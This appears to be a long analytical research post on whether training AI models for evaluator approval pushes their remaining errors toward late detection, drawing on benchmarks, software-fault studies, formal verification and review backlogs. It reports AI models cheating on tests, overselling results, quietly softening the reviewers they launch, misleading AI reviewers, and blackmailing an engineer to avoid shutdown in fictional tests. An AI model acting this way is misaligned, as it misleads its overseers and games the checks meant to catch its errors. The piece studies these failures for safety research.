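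Errors on hard tasks aren't always random, either. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that different families of models made identical mistakes on the hardest questions, possibly because their training data overlap. Rerunning one model or checking it against another would not have exposed those mistakes. Rerunning is also impractical for some agent tasks, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment can't undo the action and start again.

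Their tasks also leave out the situation the claim is about, in which the training goal is wrong. They believe the training goals behind the abilities they tested were not meaningfully wrong, and they expect the opposite result where the goal is wrong. As models improve, variance shrinks and their behavior gets closer to what training rewarded. This doesn't reduce the difference between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted, so that difference comes to account for most of the remaining error. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing an incomplete set of tests, which is a wrong goal of this kind. On such tasks, greater capability should make errors more systematic, so the argument from randomness doesn't apply.

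### Harder tasks and rarer errors

Fixed tasks are a good test of what training does to a model, but people change the work they give models as the models improve. Zhou and colleagues give the example of addition. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for arithmetic. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people began to use them as calculators, and only then could a wrong answer to 3913 + 92 mislead anyone. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar change in AI research, where agents will take on work that is harder to verify. They also note that bad behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks.

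A shift toward harder tasks can outweigh a model's improvement. Suppose late-surfacing errors occur in 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, and a new model halves both rates. If hard tasks made up 10% of the old model's work and make up 70% of the new one's, the overall rate of late-surfacing errors rises from 1.4% to 1.9%, even though the new model does better on both kinds of task.

This reply doesn't show that approval training shifts errors toward late detection, because the same thing would happen with a model that no evaluator had ever judged. It does show that the rate of errors detected late may not fall even when the error rates a developer reports do. Users aren't necessarily worse off, since the people who used to do the hard tasks made hidden errors too.

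The other reply is that reviewers may miss a larger share of AI's errors as those errors become rarer. In a 2005 study of visual search, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) raises the possibility that people will stop checking altogether once AI is accurate often enough.

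How much difference could this make? If review at delivery is the only check, then

late rate = error rate × miss rate,

where the miss rate is the fraction of errors that reviewers overlook. The late share is simply the miss rate. Less attentive reviewing therefore raises the share directly, even if the model's mix of errors never changes. Its effect on the late rate has a ceiling, because nobody can miss more than 100% of errors. If reviewers now miss 20%, inattention can multiply the late rate by five at most. A model with a tenth as many errors would still have at most half the old late rate, even if its reviewers stopped looking entirely.

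Searching an image for a target differs from reviewing a program, and automated tests aren't subject to lapses in concentration. The effect should be strongest where a person reads finished work and has little other evidence to judge it by.

### Greenblatt's forecasts

In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the overselling, early stopping and cheating he described would shrink greatly within a year, or at least stop being one of the main limits on how useful the models are. He gave about a 45% chance that these problems would disappear almost completely. Both estimates are for tasks as close to the new models' limits, and as hard to check, as his own tasks were for the models he was using. He was more confident of improvement in early stopping than in overselling.

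He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree, programs can't help, and verifying the work may be nearly as hard as doing it. He expected the forms of it that are easiest to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, partly because they get in the way of commercial use, but doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix the rest. If he is right on both counts, the total number of errors will fall while the share detected late rises.

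Eight months later, the measurable results are roughly what he expected. Fable 5's rate of dishonest coding summaries in June was about a fourteenth of Sonnet 4.6's. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, to ignore explicit constraints or to invent inputs. But it also reported that, under pressure, Mythos 5.1 is less honest than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

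The signs are less encouraging on harder work. Fable 5, the model with the 4.6% rate, also produced one of the flattering write-ups in Epoch AI's research test. A single write-up can't establish a rate, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. A rate is hard to obtain for the tasks on which Greenblatt expects the behaviour to last, because counting the failures would require a reliable check, which those tasks lack.

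## Objection: visible and hidden errors have the same causes

Hidden failures can't be counted, but that matters less if they have the same causes as visible ones, and many probably do. If carelessness produced both the misspelled variable and the billing fault, training that made the coding tool more careful by penalizing the misspelling would also prevent the billing fault, even though no reviewer noticed it.

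Missing knowledge could also cause both visible and hidden errors. A model that knows little about dates will make some date errors that crash the program at once and others that don't show up until the end of the year. Dishonesty could do the same, since a model that misreports its work will make some false claims that people catch and others that they miss.

This objection holds that approval training itself removes hidden errors, because training against the errors that evaluators catch is enough to correct the causes of the errors they miss. The objection from capability, by contrast, relied mostly on improvements from outside approval training.

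For that to work, the two kinds of error must share causes, and training must change those causes rather than just remove the visible errors. A coding tool penalized for misspellings might learn to run its code once before delivering it. This would eliminate crashes on the first run, but the code would still fail in December.

### How much sharing is enough

In the worked example, a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, of which 80 are caught early and 20 surface late. Suppose carelessness causes all 80 early errors and 14 of the late ones, and training removes 90% of careless errors. That leaves 8 early errors and 7.4 late ones (1.4 from carelessness and 6 from other causes). The rate of late errors falls by 63%, but their share of all errors rises from 20% to 48%.

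Let c be the fraction of late errors that come from the common cause, and let f be the fraction of that cause's errors that training removes. If the common cause accounts for all the early errors, then

new odds of late to early = old odds × (1 − cf) / (1 − f).

As long as training removes anything at all, the odds stay the same only when c is 1. With f at 90%, the example gives these results:

| Late errors from the common cause | Early errors left | Late errors left | Fall in late rate | New late share |
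|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 2.0 | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 8 | 3.8 | 81% | 32% |
| 70% | 8 | 7.4 | 63% | 48% |
| 50% | 8 | 11.0 | 45% | 58% |
| 0% | 8 | 20.0 | 0% | 71% |

Even a modest overlap in causes lets training reduce the rate of late errors considerably. But the share of remaining errors that surface late rises noticeably when only a tenth of late errors have a separate cause. More effective training raises that share further. If 70% of late errors come from the common cause and training removes 99% of that cause's errors, 0.8 early errors and about 6.1 late ones remain, so 88% are late.

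The table assumes that carelessness causes every early error, which is unlikely. If it caused 70% of both kinds, the share of errors that are late would stay at 20% however well the training worked. If it caused a larger share of the late errors than of the early ones, that figure would fall. The objection therefore holds only if training reduces a cause that matters at least as much for late errors as for early ones. But training responds to the errors that evaluators catch, so it will tend to act most on whatever causes the most of those, whether or not it causes as large a share of the late errors.

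### Faults found before and after release

Long before AI wrote any code, software engineers were asking whether visible faults predict hidden ones. They usually compare *modules*, the separate units that make up a large program. Modules that are harder to write, or were written by more careless programmers, should have more faults of both kinds.

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) found the opposite in two releases of a large commercial system, reported in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*. The modules with the most faults before release had among the fewest afterwards, and the modules with the most faults after release had among the fewest in testing. Modules with no later faults accounted for 93% of the faults found in testing for one of the releases and 77% for the other.

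Two later studies of telecommunications software reached a different result. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, found that, in three projects, modules with many faults before release tended to have many after it. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, found the same in five releases of an Ericsson telephone-exchange product. In those releases, modules with no faults after release had contained only 2% to 26% of the faults found in testing. The correlation between a module's faults before and after release ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, which means the count before release accounts for about 7% to 77% of the variation in the count afterwards.

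Differences in testing could explain the conflict. Two modules might each have 20 faults, all due to the same carelessness. If one team tests its module thoroughly and finds 18, while another tests lightly and finds 8, the first module will look worse before release but much better afterwards, with 2 faults left rather than 12. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on testing effort or on how heavily customers used each module, so they warn that their result isn't a general law. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite another project in which most of the faults found in use came from modules that had looked clean in testing. The next project by the same experienced developers didn't repeat the pattern, and the researchers who studied both projects attributed the difference to uneven review and testing.

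Together, these studies moderately support the objection. Visible faults often predict hidden ones, but the strength of the link varies a great deal, even between releases of one product. The studies also define "after release" differently. The original study included the first year of use, while Galinac Grbac and colleagues counted only faults found when engineers tested the product in the customer's network, before it went into operation. Faults that take a year to surface may be less closely tied to the ones found in testing.

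### Solving the task and foreseeing the defect

A recent benchmark, Foresight-SWE, examines the same question in AI systems. To build it, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, searched the histories of 35 open-source projects for pairs of code changes in which the second fixed a defect that the first had introduced. Of 11,609 candidate pairs, they kept the 492 for which they could rebuild the old software and confirm the defect by running tests, then chose 212 of those for the benchmark.

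These errors surfaced late. The median time between the two changes was 88 days, and the longest was more than three years. In one pair, a contributor changed how Pytest, a testing tool for Python, recognises a folder of installed packages, making it look for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but conda, a popular package manager, doesn't create that file, so Pytest treated the packages' own tests as the user's. Users were reporting the breakage 23 days later.

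Patel and colleagues gave 11 models the task behind each first change, with no hint of the later defect. They then ran the tests for the stated task and, separately, the tests that developers had written for the repair. On average, the models solved 60.7% of the stated tasks, but only 14.8% without the defect. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%. Defects that produce a wrong answer without any error message were harder to avoid, with an average success rate of 12.5%, compared with 18.5% for defects that cause a visible error.

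The models mostly had the skill to write the correct code. When the researchers described the defect to five of the models and asked for a repair, they succeeded 91.2% of the time, but the same five had avoided it unprompted in 19.9% of cases. In one task, the models had to reorder steps in a Python library, and the new order made the program read a stream of values twice. The stream could only be read once, so the second read returned nothing. All eleven models missed the problem, which can be fixed with a single line.

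This counts against the idea that one lack of ability explains both kinds of error. Missing knowledge could still be a partial cause, because a description of the defect can also supply a fact that the model didn't know or hadn't thought of, such as conda's missing marker file.

If visible and hidden errors had the same causes, models that solve more of the stated tasks should also handle more of the later defects. Patel and colleagues measure how well models handle later defects with an *anticipation score*, the average fraction of the later tests that a model's code passes, whether or not the code solved the stated task. The share of stated tasks solved ranges from 18% to 92% across the models, but the anticipation score stays between 20% and 32%. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two, but it is about −0.3 when calculated from the published scores.

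With only eleven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The data are compatible with correlations from roughly −0.8 to 0.3, so the true relationship might be negative, absent or weakly positive. The strong positive correlation we would expect if the objection were right looks unlikely.

The models also worked in different *harnesses*, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The OpenAI and Anthropic models used their developers' harnesses, while the six models with downloadable weights shared a simpler one. Differences between harnesses don't seem to explain the result, since the correlation among those six models alone is about −0.5.

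A subtler problem could be hiding a positive link. Some of the original changes broke something that had worked before. A model that fails such a task by changing very little leaves the old behaviour intact, so it may pass the later tests without having foreseen anything. The checks that Patel and colleagues describe don't rule this out, and this effect would help the weakest models most.

The scores for four of the models show how visible and hidden failures interact. The first two columns of figures come from subtracting the published rates.

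| Model | Fails the stated task | Solves it but leaves the defect | Solves it and avoids the defect | Anticipation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.6% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 8.0% | 71.2% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.6% | 66.0% | 18.4% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.2% | 53.3% | 24.5% | 30.6% |

Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Qwen3.5-27B pass a similar fraction of the later tests, but Qwen3.8 Flash Next delivers working code that contains the hidden defect almost six times as often. This can happen without visible errors turning into hidden ones, because Qwen3.5-27B usually fails the stated task, and a reviewer would send its code back before the hidden defect could hurt anyone. The reviewer would accept the stronger model's code, so removing visible errors brings more hidden ones into use even if training creates no new ones.

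For someone who accepts whatever passes the tests, the important figure is the fraction of solved tasks that also avoid the defect. The paper doesn't report this figure either, but dividing its two averages gives 24%, and the models range from 14% to 33%. About three quarters of the code that passes therefore contains the later defect. Qwen3.5-27B solved the fewest tasks but has the highest fraction. This probably makes it look better than it is, since a weak model tends to solve the easier tasks, and all the models avoided more defects on those.

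None of this shows that models are worse than people. Every pair is in the benchmark because a human developer introduced the defect and human reviewers missed it, so those people score zero on these tasks. The benchmark omits defects that people avoided and those that nobody has found yet. It also doesn't compare models before and after approval training, or compare two training methods, so a weak link between visible and hidden errors across models is little evidence of how training affected either.

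### Asking for more care

Carelessness is the easiest proposed cause to test, because researchers can ask a model to take more care. Patel and colleagues tried this with three models. In one condition, they prompted the model to think about edge cases and details that the task description might leave out. In another, the model reviewed its finished work and fixed any problems it found.

| Model and condition | Stated tasks solved | Solved and defect avoided |
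|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal prompt | 84.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told to consider edge cases | 82.6% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, self-review | 69.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, normal prompt | 77.8% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to consider edge cases | 75.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, self-review | 68.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, normal prompt | 59.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to consider edge cases | 44.8% | 13.7% |
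| Claude Sonnet 5, self-review | 57.1% | 18.4% |

Self-review helped all three models avoid more of the later defects, although the paper's introduction says code-review tools didn't help. The edge-case prompt helped Sol and Opus 5 but not Sonnet 5.

Some of the hidden errors therefore come from something like carelessness, and a sentence in the prompt can reduce them. But if carelessness had also caused the visible failures, those should have fallen too. Instead, they rose in every condition, by as much as 15 percentage points. In a task from aiohttp, a Python networking library, Opus 5 normally solved the stated problem and left the later defect in place. With the edge-case prompt, it fixed that defect in advance, but it also tidied up other code and broke the tests for the original task.

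The best result, 35.9%, is still far below the 91.5% that Opus 5 achieved when it was told what the defect was. Training that rewarded foresight, unlike a prompt, might avoid the extra breakage. But it would need evaluators who could check for foresight, which the researchers could do only because developers had already found and fixed each defect.

### Four checks on the same programs

An error that is hidden from one check may be obvious to another, so the amount of sharing also depends on which check decides what counts as visible. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, ran four kinds of check on 8,918 short C++ programs. Three language models wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the others as solutions to the same programming-contest problems. The checks were:

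- *functional tests*, which compare a program's output with the right answer
- *static analysis*, which scans the code for suspicious patterns without running it
- *sanitizers*, which watch a running program for violations such as writing outside its own memory
- *model checking*, which searches mathematically for any input that would cause a violation, up to a fixed number of loop repetitions.

The sanitizers found violations in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and only 2.6% of the human ones. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, the AI code still had 2.15 times the odds of a violation. Yet the AI and human code looked about equally safe in static analysis. One tool flagged between 33% and 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones, and a second flagged the human code more often.

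Static-analysis warnings would not have revealed the difference between these models, because the warnings depended more on a program's length than on who wrote it. Training a model to trigger fewer warnings might therefore just make its programs shorter and do little about the memory errors.

The functional test results give the objection more support. Programs that passed more of the tests were much less likely to trigger a sanitizer, which suggests visible and hidden errors tend to occur in the same programs. But part of this correlation may come from counting the same error twice, because a program that corrupts its own memory often also gives a wrong answer. The sanitizers also ran on the same inputs as the tests, so they could find only the violations that those inputs caused.

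Among programs that passed every test, the order reversed. The sanitizers flagged 1.8% of the AI programs (14 of 764) and 3.6% of the human ones (27 of 748). A reviewer who relied on the tests would accept all of these programs. But the two groups aren't very comparable. Only 19% of the AI programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones, so the problems that the models solved completely may have been easier. The human programs were also solutions that the contest had accepted, while the AI programs were first attempts.

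Model checking gave the opposite result from the sanitizers, with AI code having 0.75 times the odds of a violation. But it produced a conclusive result for only 40% of the programs, and many of its findings involve inputs that the contest rules exclude. The two methods rarely flagged the same program. Of the 657 programs that the sanitizers flagged among those that ran at least one test, the model checker flagged only 120, mostly because it ran out of time on the others or couldn't read them.

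The kinds of violation also differed by author. The models' code had about eight times as many integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, while the human code had more reads beyond the end of a list. If general carelessness caused all of these errors, the more careless author's code would probably have more of each kind. Several narrower causes seem more likely, and training that corrects one might not affect the others.

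Mahmud and colleagues tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, which are well behind current systems, and they make no claim about leading models. They used short contest problems that are not much like commercial software.

### Whether training reaches the cause

Even if visible and hidden errors have exactly the same causes, training against the visible ones reduces the hidden ones only if it changes those causes. The most direct evidence concerns misbehaviour, not coding faults. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tried several ways to train models out of this behaviour and checked whether each also improved behaviour in other situations.

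The researchers first used examples that closely resembled the tests. Each offered an AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these reduced its misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used in RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model was poor at recognising proper behaviour in such situations.

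Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons cut the rate much further, to about 3%, and a larger set cut it to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit that covered other situations, so it removed errors selectively, with the test in the role of the evaluator. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

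Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. It had trained on scenarios like these and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

Training on another set of examples did carry over. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI faces no temptation itself. This training also cut misbehaviour on the original tests to about 1%, using about 1/28 as much text as the large test-like set, and it produced the best overall score on the broader audit. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without that rewriting.

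Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also transferred, lowering the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% even though the texts looked nothing like the tests. Further training with rewards didn't undo such gains.

So one kind of training reached the cause of the failure and another largely missed it, though the test results looked excellent after both. In the formula above, c depends partly on how developers train, as well as on the errors themselves. This result is some of the best support for the objection, because it shows that training in one setting can improve behaviour in very different ones. But the successful examples taught general principles, whereas ordinary approval training works from a collection of mistakes that evaluators have caught.

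The investigation also counts against conversion in this one case. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour and concluded that it mostly hadn't. Safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared the models for situations where they could use tools and act on their own. When the researchers added tool descriptions to those chats, misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools didn't help with the requests.

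It is less clear how far this extends to other failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, working by itself, trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including violations of privacy. Scores improved on all ten, and the models did not become less capable. But we would see better scores on the benchmarks being trained for whether or not the training had reached the underlying cause, as the test-like examples showed.

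Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, he reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently take effect only in a narrow range of situations. The team now prioritizes tracing unwanted behaviours to their root causes. If successful, this could show directly whether a visible failure and a hidden one have the same cause, which comparing error counts cannot do.

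Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on easily checked work will carry over to the tasks that worry them most. Supporters point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing reliably, as they do pictures of buses, so good writing is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to supervise.

They consider a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. The tasks are closely related and probably draw on much of the same knowledge. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict bad measurements, and its high scores won't reveal the problem. Somebody would have to judge the new experiments correctly to find out whether the skill had transferred, and people find that hard. Better theories of how training generalizes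 might help, as might better ways of evaluating the work itself.

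## Objection: reviewers and tools improve along with the models

The argument that training leaves behind the errors evaluators miss assumes that evaluators don't improve. But a developer who has built a better coding model can also use it to review code, write tests and prove that programs work. The next generation of evaluators may then easily catch errors that the last one missed.

Errors that surface late can improve the evaluators. When the billing function fails in December, the shop's engineers can add a December date to their tests, and the AI developer can turn the failure into a training example. The Foresight-SWE benchmark also turns defects that surface late into tests, on a larger scale.

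The evidence that evaluators are improving is strong. It is less clear whether people can keep up with what the new tools find, or what happens when developers train on those tools' verdicts.

### AI critics

For several years, researchers have used models to help people find errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries with the help of a model's critiques than they did alone. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in ChatGPT's code to the people rating it. Recchia and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2025 on long solutions in which experts had marked the errors, covering five areas including medicine and coding. Experts still did better than the best model on some of the tasks.

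Progress since then has been fast, at least in computer security. At the start of 2025, language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in an academic benchmark called CyberGym. In 2026 they found over 85%, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The share they missed fell from more than 80% to less than 15%. A reviewer that improved this much would cut the number of errors that surface late to less than a fifth, even if programmers made as many mistakes as before. The gain on unknown flaws could be smaller, because a benchmark can only include flaws that somebody has already found. But volunteers who maintain open-source software have also noticed that AI tools, which used to send them mostly worthless reports, now send good ones.

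Software can also recognize many security flaws relatively easily, because they make a program crash or write outside its own memory. The billing function has a *logic bug*, meaning it breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave, here that a year has twelve months. Logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. Unlike a crash detector, a model that reads the code can infer the unstated rule.

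The new tools don't make the old ones redundant. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google uses on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a *fuzzer*, which generates large numbers of test programs and checks for failures, while BigSleep uses a language model. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Comparing their finds this way tends to underestimate the overlap, which was about 60% in experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. On either figure, many flaws were within reach of only one of the tools, so Groß recommends running both.

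### Proofs instead of tests

A test checks a program on particular inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs suit language models. The model writes the proof, and a small program called a *proof checker* verifies each step. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

A reliable proof checker is about the best evaluator that could support this objection. Training a model to satisfy one is safe in a way that training it to satisfy a hurried reviewer isn't, because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

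Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that testers use to feed inputs into the libraries, and they show that each will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux.

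The billing function could pass a proof like this, since returning month 13 isn't a crash. To catch the fault, someone would have to try to prove that the function always returns a real month. They wouldn't need to think of December in advance, because the proof would fail there. This makes proofs better than tests at finding errors that reviewers didn't anticipate, as long as someone can say what the program should do.

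Mathematicians face the same issue when they check theorems by computer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines in 11 days, in the language Lean. The next month, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

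Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows the numbers to be zero. That version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it and the mistake would be found. But if a statement were true but weaker than intended, Lean would accept a proof of it.

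For big theorems, even reading the statement is hard work. The statement of the classification relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the ones for the 26 exceptional groups. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works. A reader can also misunderstand what somebody has checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, around 38 of the code files don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that they did, but someone who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved its main theorem.

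The written argument can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in its paper. An AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds as soon as Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but an error in the written proof could survive and mislead people who later use its method.

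### Why better tools can make latency look worse

Translating the classification into Lean exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints and mistakes in tables, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, a key component of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom supplied a new proof.

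That error had a detection latency of 40 years, but no table of latencies would have included it until a better tool found it in 2026. The discovery added that long latency to the record, even though the error would have stayed hidden longer without the tool.

This can distort averages. Suppose a program's developers find ten bugs a year, each 30 days after it was written. Then they buy a tool that also finds five bugs from ten years ago. The mean latency of the bugs they find that year jumps from 30 days to about 1,237, although nobody is writing worse code and the program has five fewer undetected bugs. The median is still 30 days, but it would jump too if the tool had found more than ten old bugs.

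The same models that write code also search old code for bugs, so an analyst who compared the years before and after AI coding tools arrived might see such a jump and wrongly conclude that AI writes errors that take longer to find. Grouping errors by the date they were made, instead of the date they were found, avoids this mistake. Right-censoring will still make the recent groups look too good for a while, because the errors that take longest to find won't have been counted yet.

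### Reviewers that share the author's blind spots

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that reviewers could still understand what models were doing by looking at it directly. They sometimes needed another model's help, but only because there was so much to read. He expected this to change as models began to do things too complex for people to understand, with problems too subtle for them to catch.

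Greenblatt's experience in April 2026 is mostly compatible with this. A quick spot check was enough to show him that a model had left a program running on its old code. The difficulty was knowing where to look and having the time. As models produce more work than people can read, other models do more of the reviewing. The objection then depends on whether those reviewers miss different things from the models whose work they review.

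Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect from their accuracies alone. In its simplest form it is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

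Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. A model reviewing the other's answers would then share more than half of the author's errors, compared with one in ten if their mistakes were independent.

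Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The second result weakens the objection more, because a new reviewer could be more accurate than the old one and still miss a larger fraction of the author's remaining errors. Bowkis and colleagues point to shared training data, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and reward models, whose biases every model trained on them inherits. Using quite different kinds of checks should help, as it did for V8, because fuzzers and proof checkers don't learn from the same data as a language model.

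AI reviewers can also be too trusting. In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that a separate copy of the model gives a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if he tells it to be critical and not to believe existing descriptions. On harder work, he keeps running into problems. When a model launches its own reviewers, it sometimes gives them instructions that make the review much gentler. Its write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that it has achieved something it hasn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt has told them to look for that specific kind of cheating. Reviewers who haven't been told what cheating to look for are much more likely to miss it.

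Reviewers' scores can still be weak guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheat get less done but look better. Anyone who ran a model several times and kept the run with the best review would then tend to keep the cheating ones, which optimizes for evaluators' approval even without training.

Greenblatt attributes these failures to a mix of gullible reviewers and misleading authors. Excuses such as calling a skipped step "future work" are less effective on people than on AI reviewers. If a human user even hints that something is missing, the model is far more likely to go back and do it. Newer models may be harder to fool, but they may also write more persuasive reports, so progress in reviewing has to be measured against reports written by models of the same generation.

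### More reports than people can handle

Better tools find more errors, but someone has to confirm and fix them. Over six months, Anthropic used its models to scan important software and found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities. By October 2026, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is how many findings people can confirm.

Fixing the flaws takes even longer. Much of this scanning was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which found that seven months after the project began, developers had fixed only 217 of the thousands of flaws it had reported. Detection latency doesn't include this wait, but an error on an unread list is as dangerous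 to the software's users as one that nobody has found.

A similar queue has formed at GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. When a project announces a security flaw, GitHub reviews the notice and adds it to a database that sends automatic alerts to other projects using the same code. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents on the Patch Path* that the median wait for this review, for flaws announced through GitHub's own system, rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 5.7 days in May and 41.4 days in September.

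The number of reviewed notices rose sharply over the same period. The database gained 10,492 between January and late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. GitHub blames the delays on the volume of submissions. The timing fits, but Segal and colleagues caution that timestamps alone can't establish the cause. They suggest that coding agents may have made changes easier to prepare but not to review. Notices whose fixes showed signs of AI involvement waited about as long as others published in the same months, so the delay wasn't specific to AI-written fixes.

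These waits start after somebody has found the flaw, and GitHub's staff are reviewing notices rather than new code, but queues build up the same way in any kind of review. If a team can check 100 items a week and receives 150, it is 500 items behind after ten weeks, and each new arrival waits five weeks. A modest excess of work can cause long delays, which keep growing until the team gets faster, fewer items arrive, or somebody lowers the standard of checking, which would directly raise the late rate.

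AI could also help fix vulnerabilities, but results so far are mixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet (2026) had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six recent vulnerabilities under various conditions. The models rarely blocked every known way of exploiting a flaw without breaking something else. Often they blocked only some of them, or added fragile code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The researchers chose complex, high-impact vulnerabilities, so the success rate on everyday bugs is probably higher. But a patch that passes its tests without fixing the flaw is worse than an open report, because people assume the problem is solved and stop looking for it.

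### When the better evaluator becomes the target

If a developer uses a better evaluator only to check finished work, it catches errors that would otherwise have surfaced late. But using it in training also teaches the model to satisfy that evaluator.

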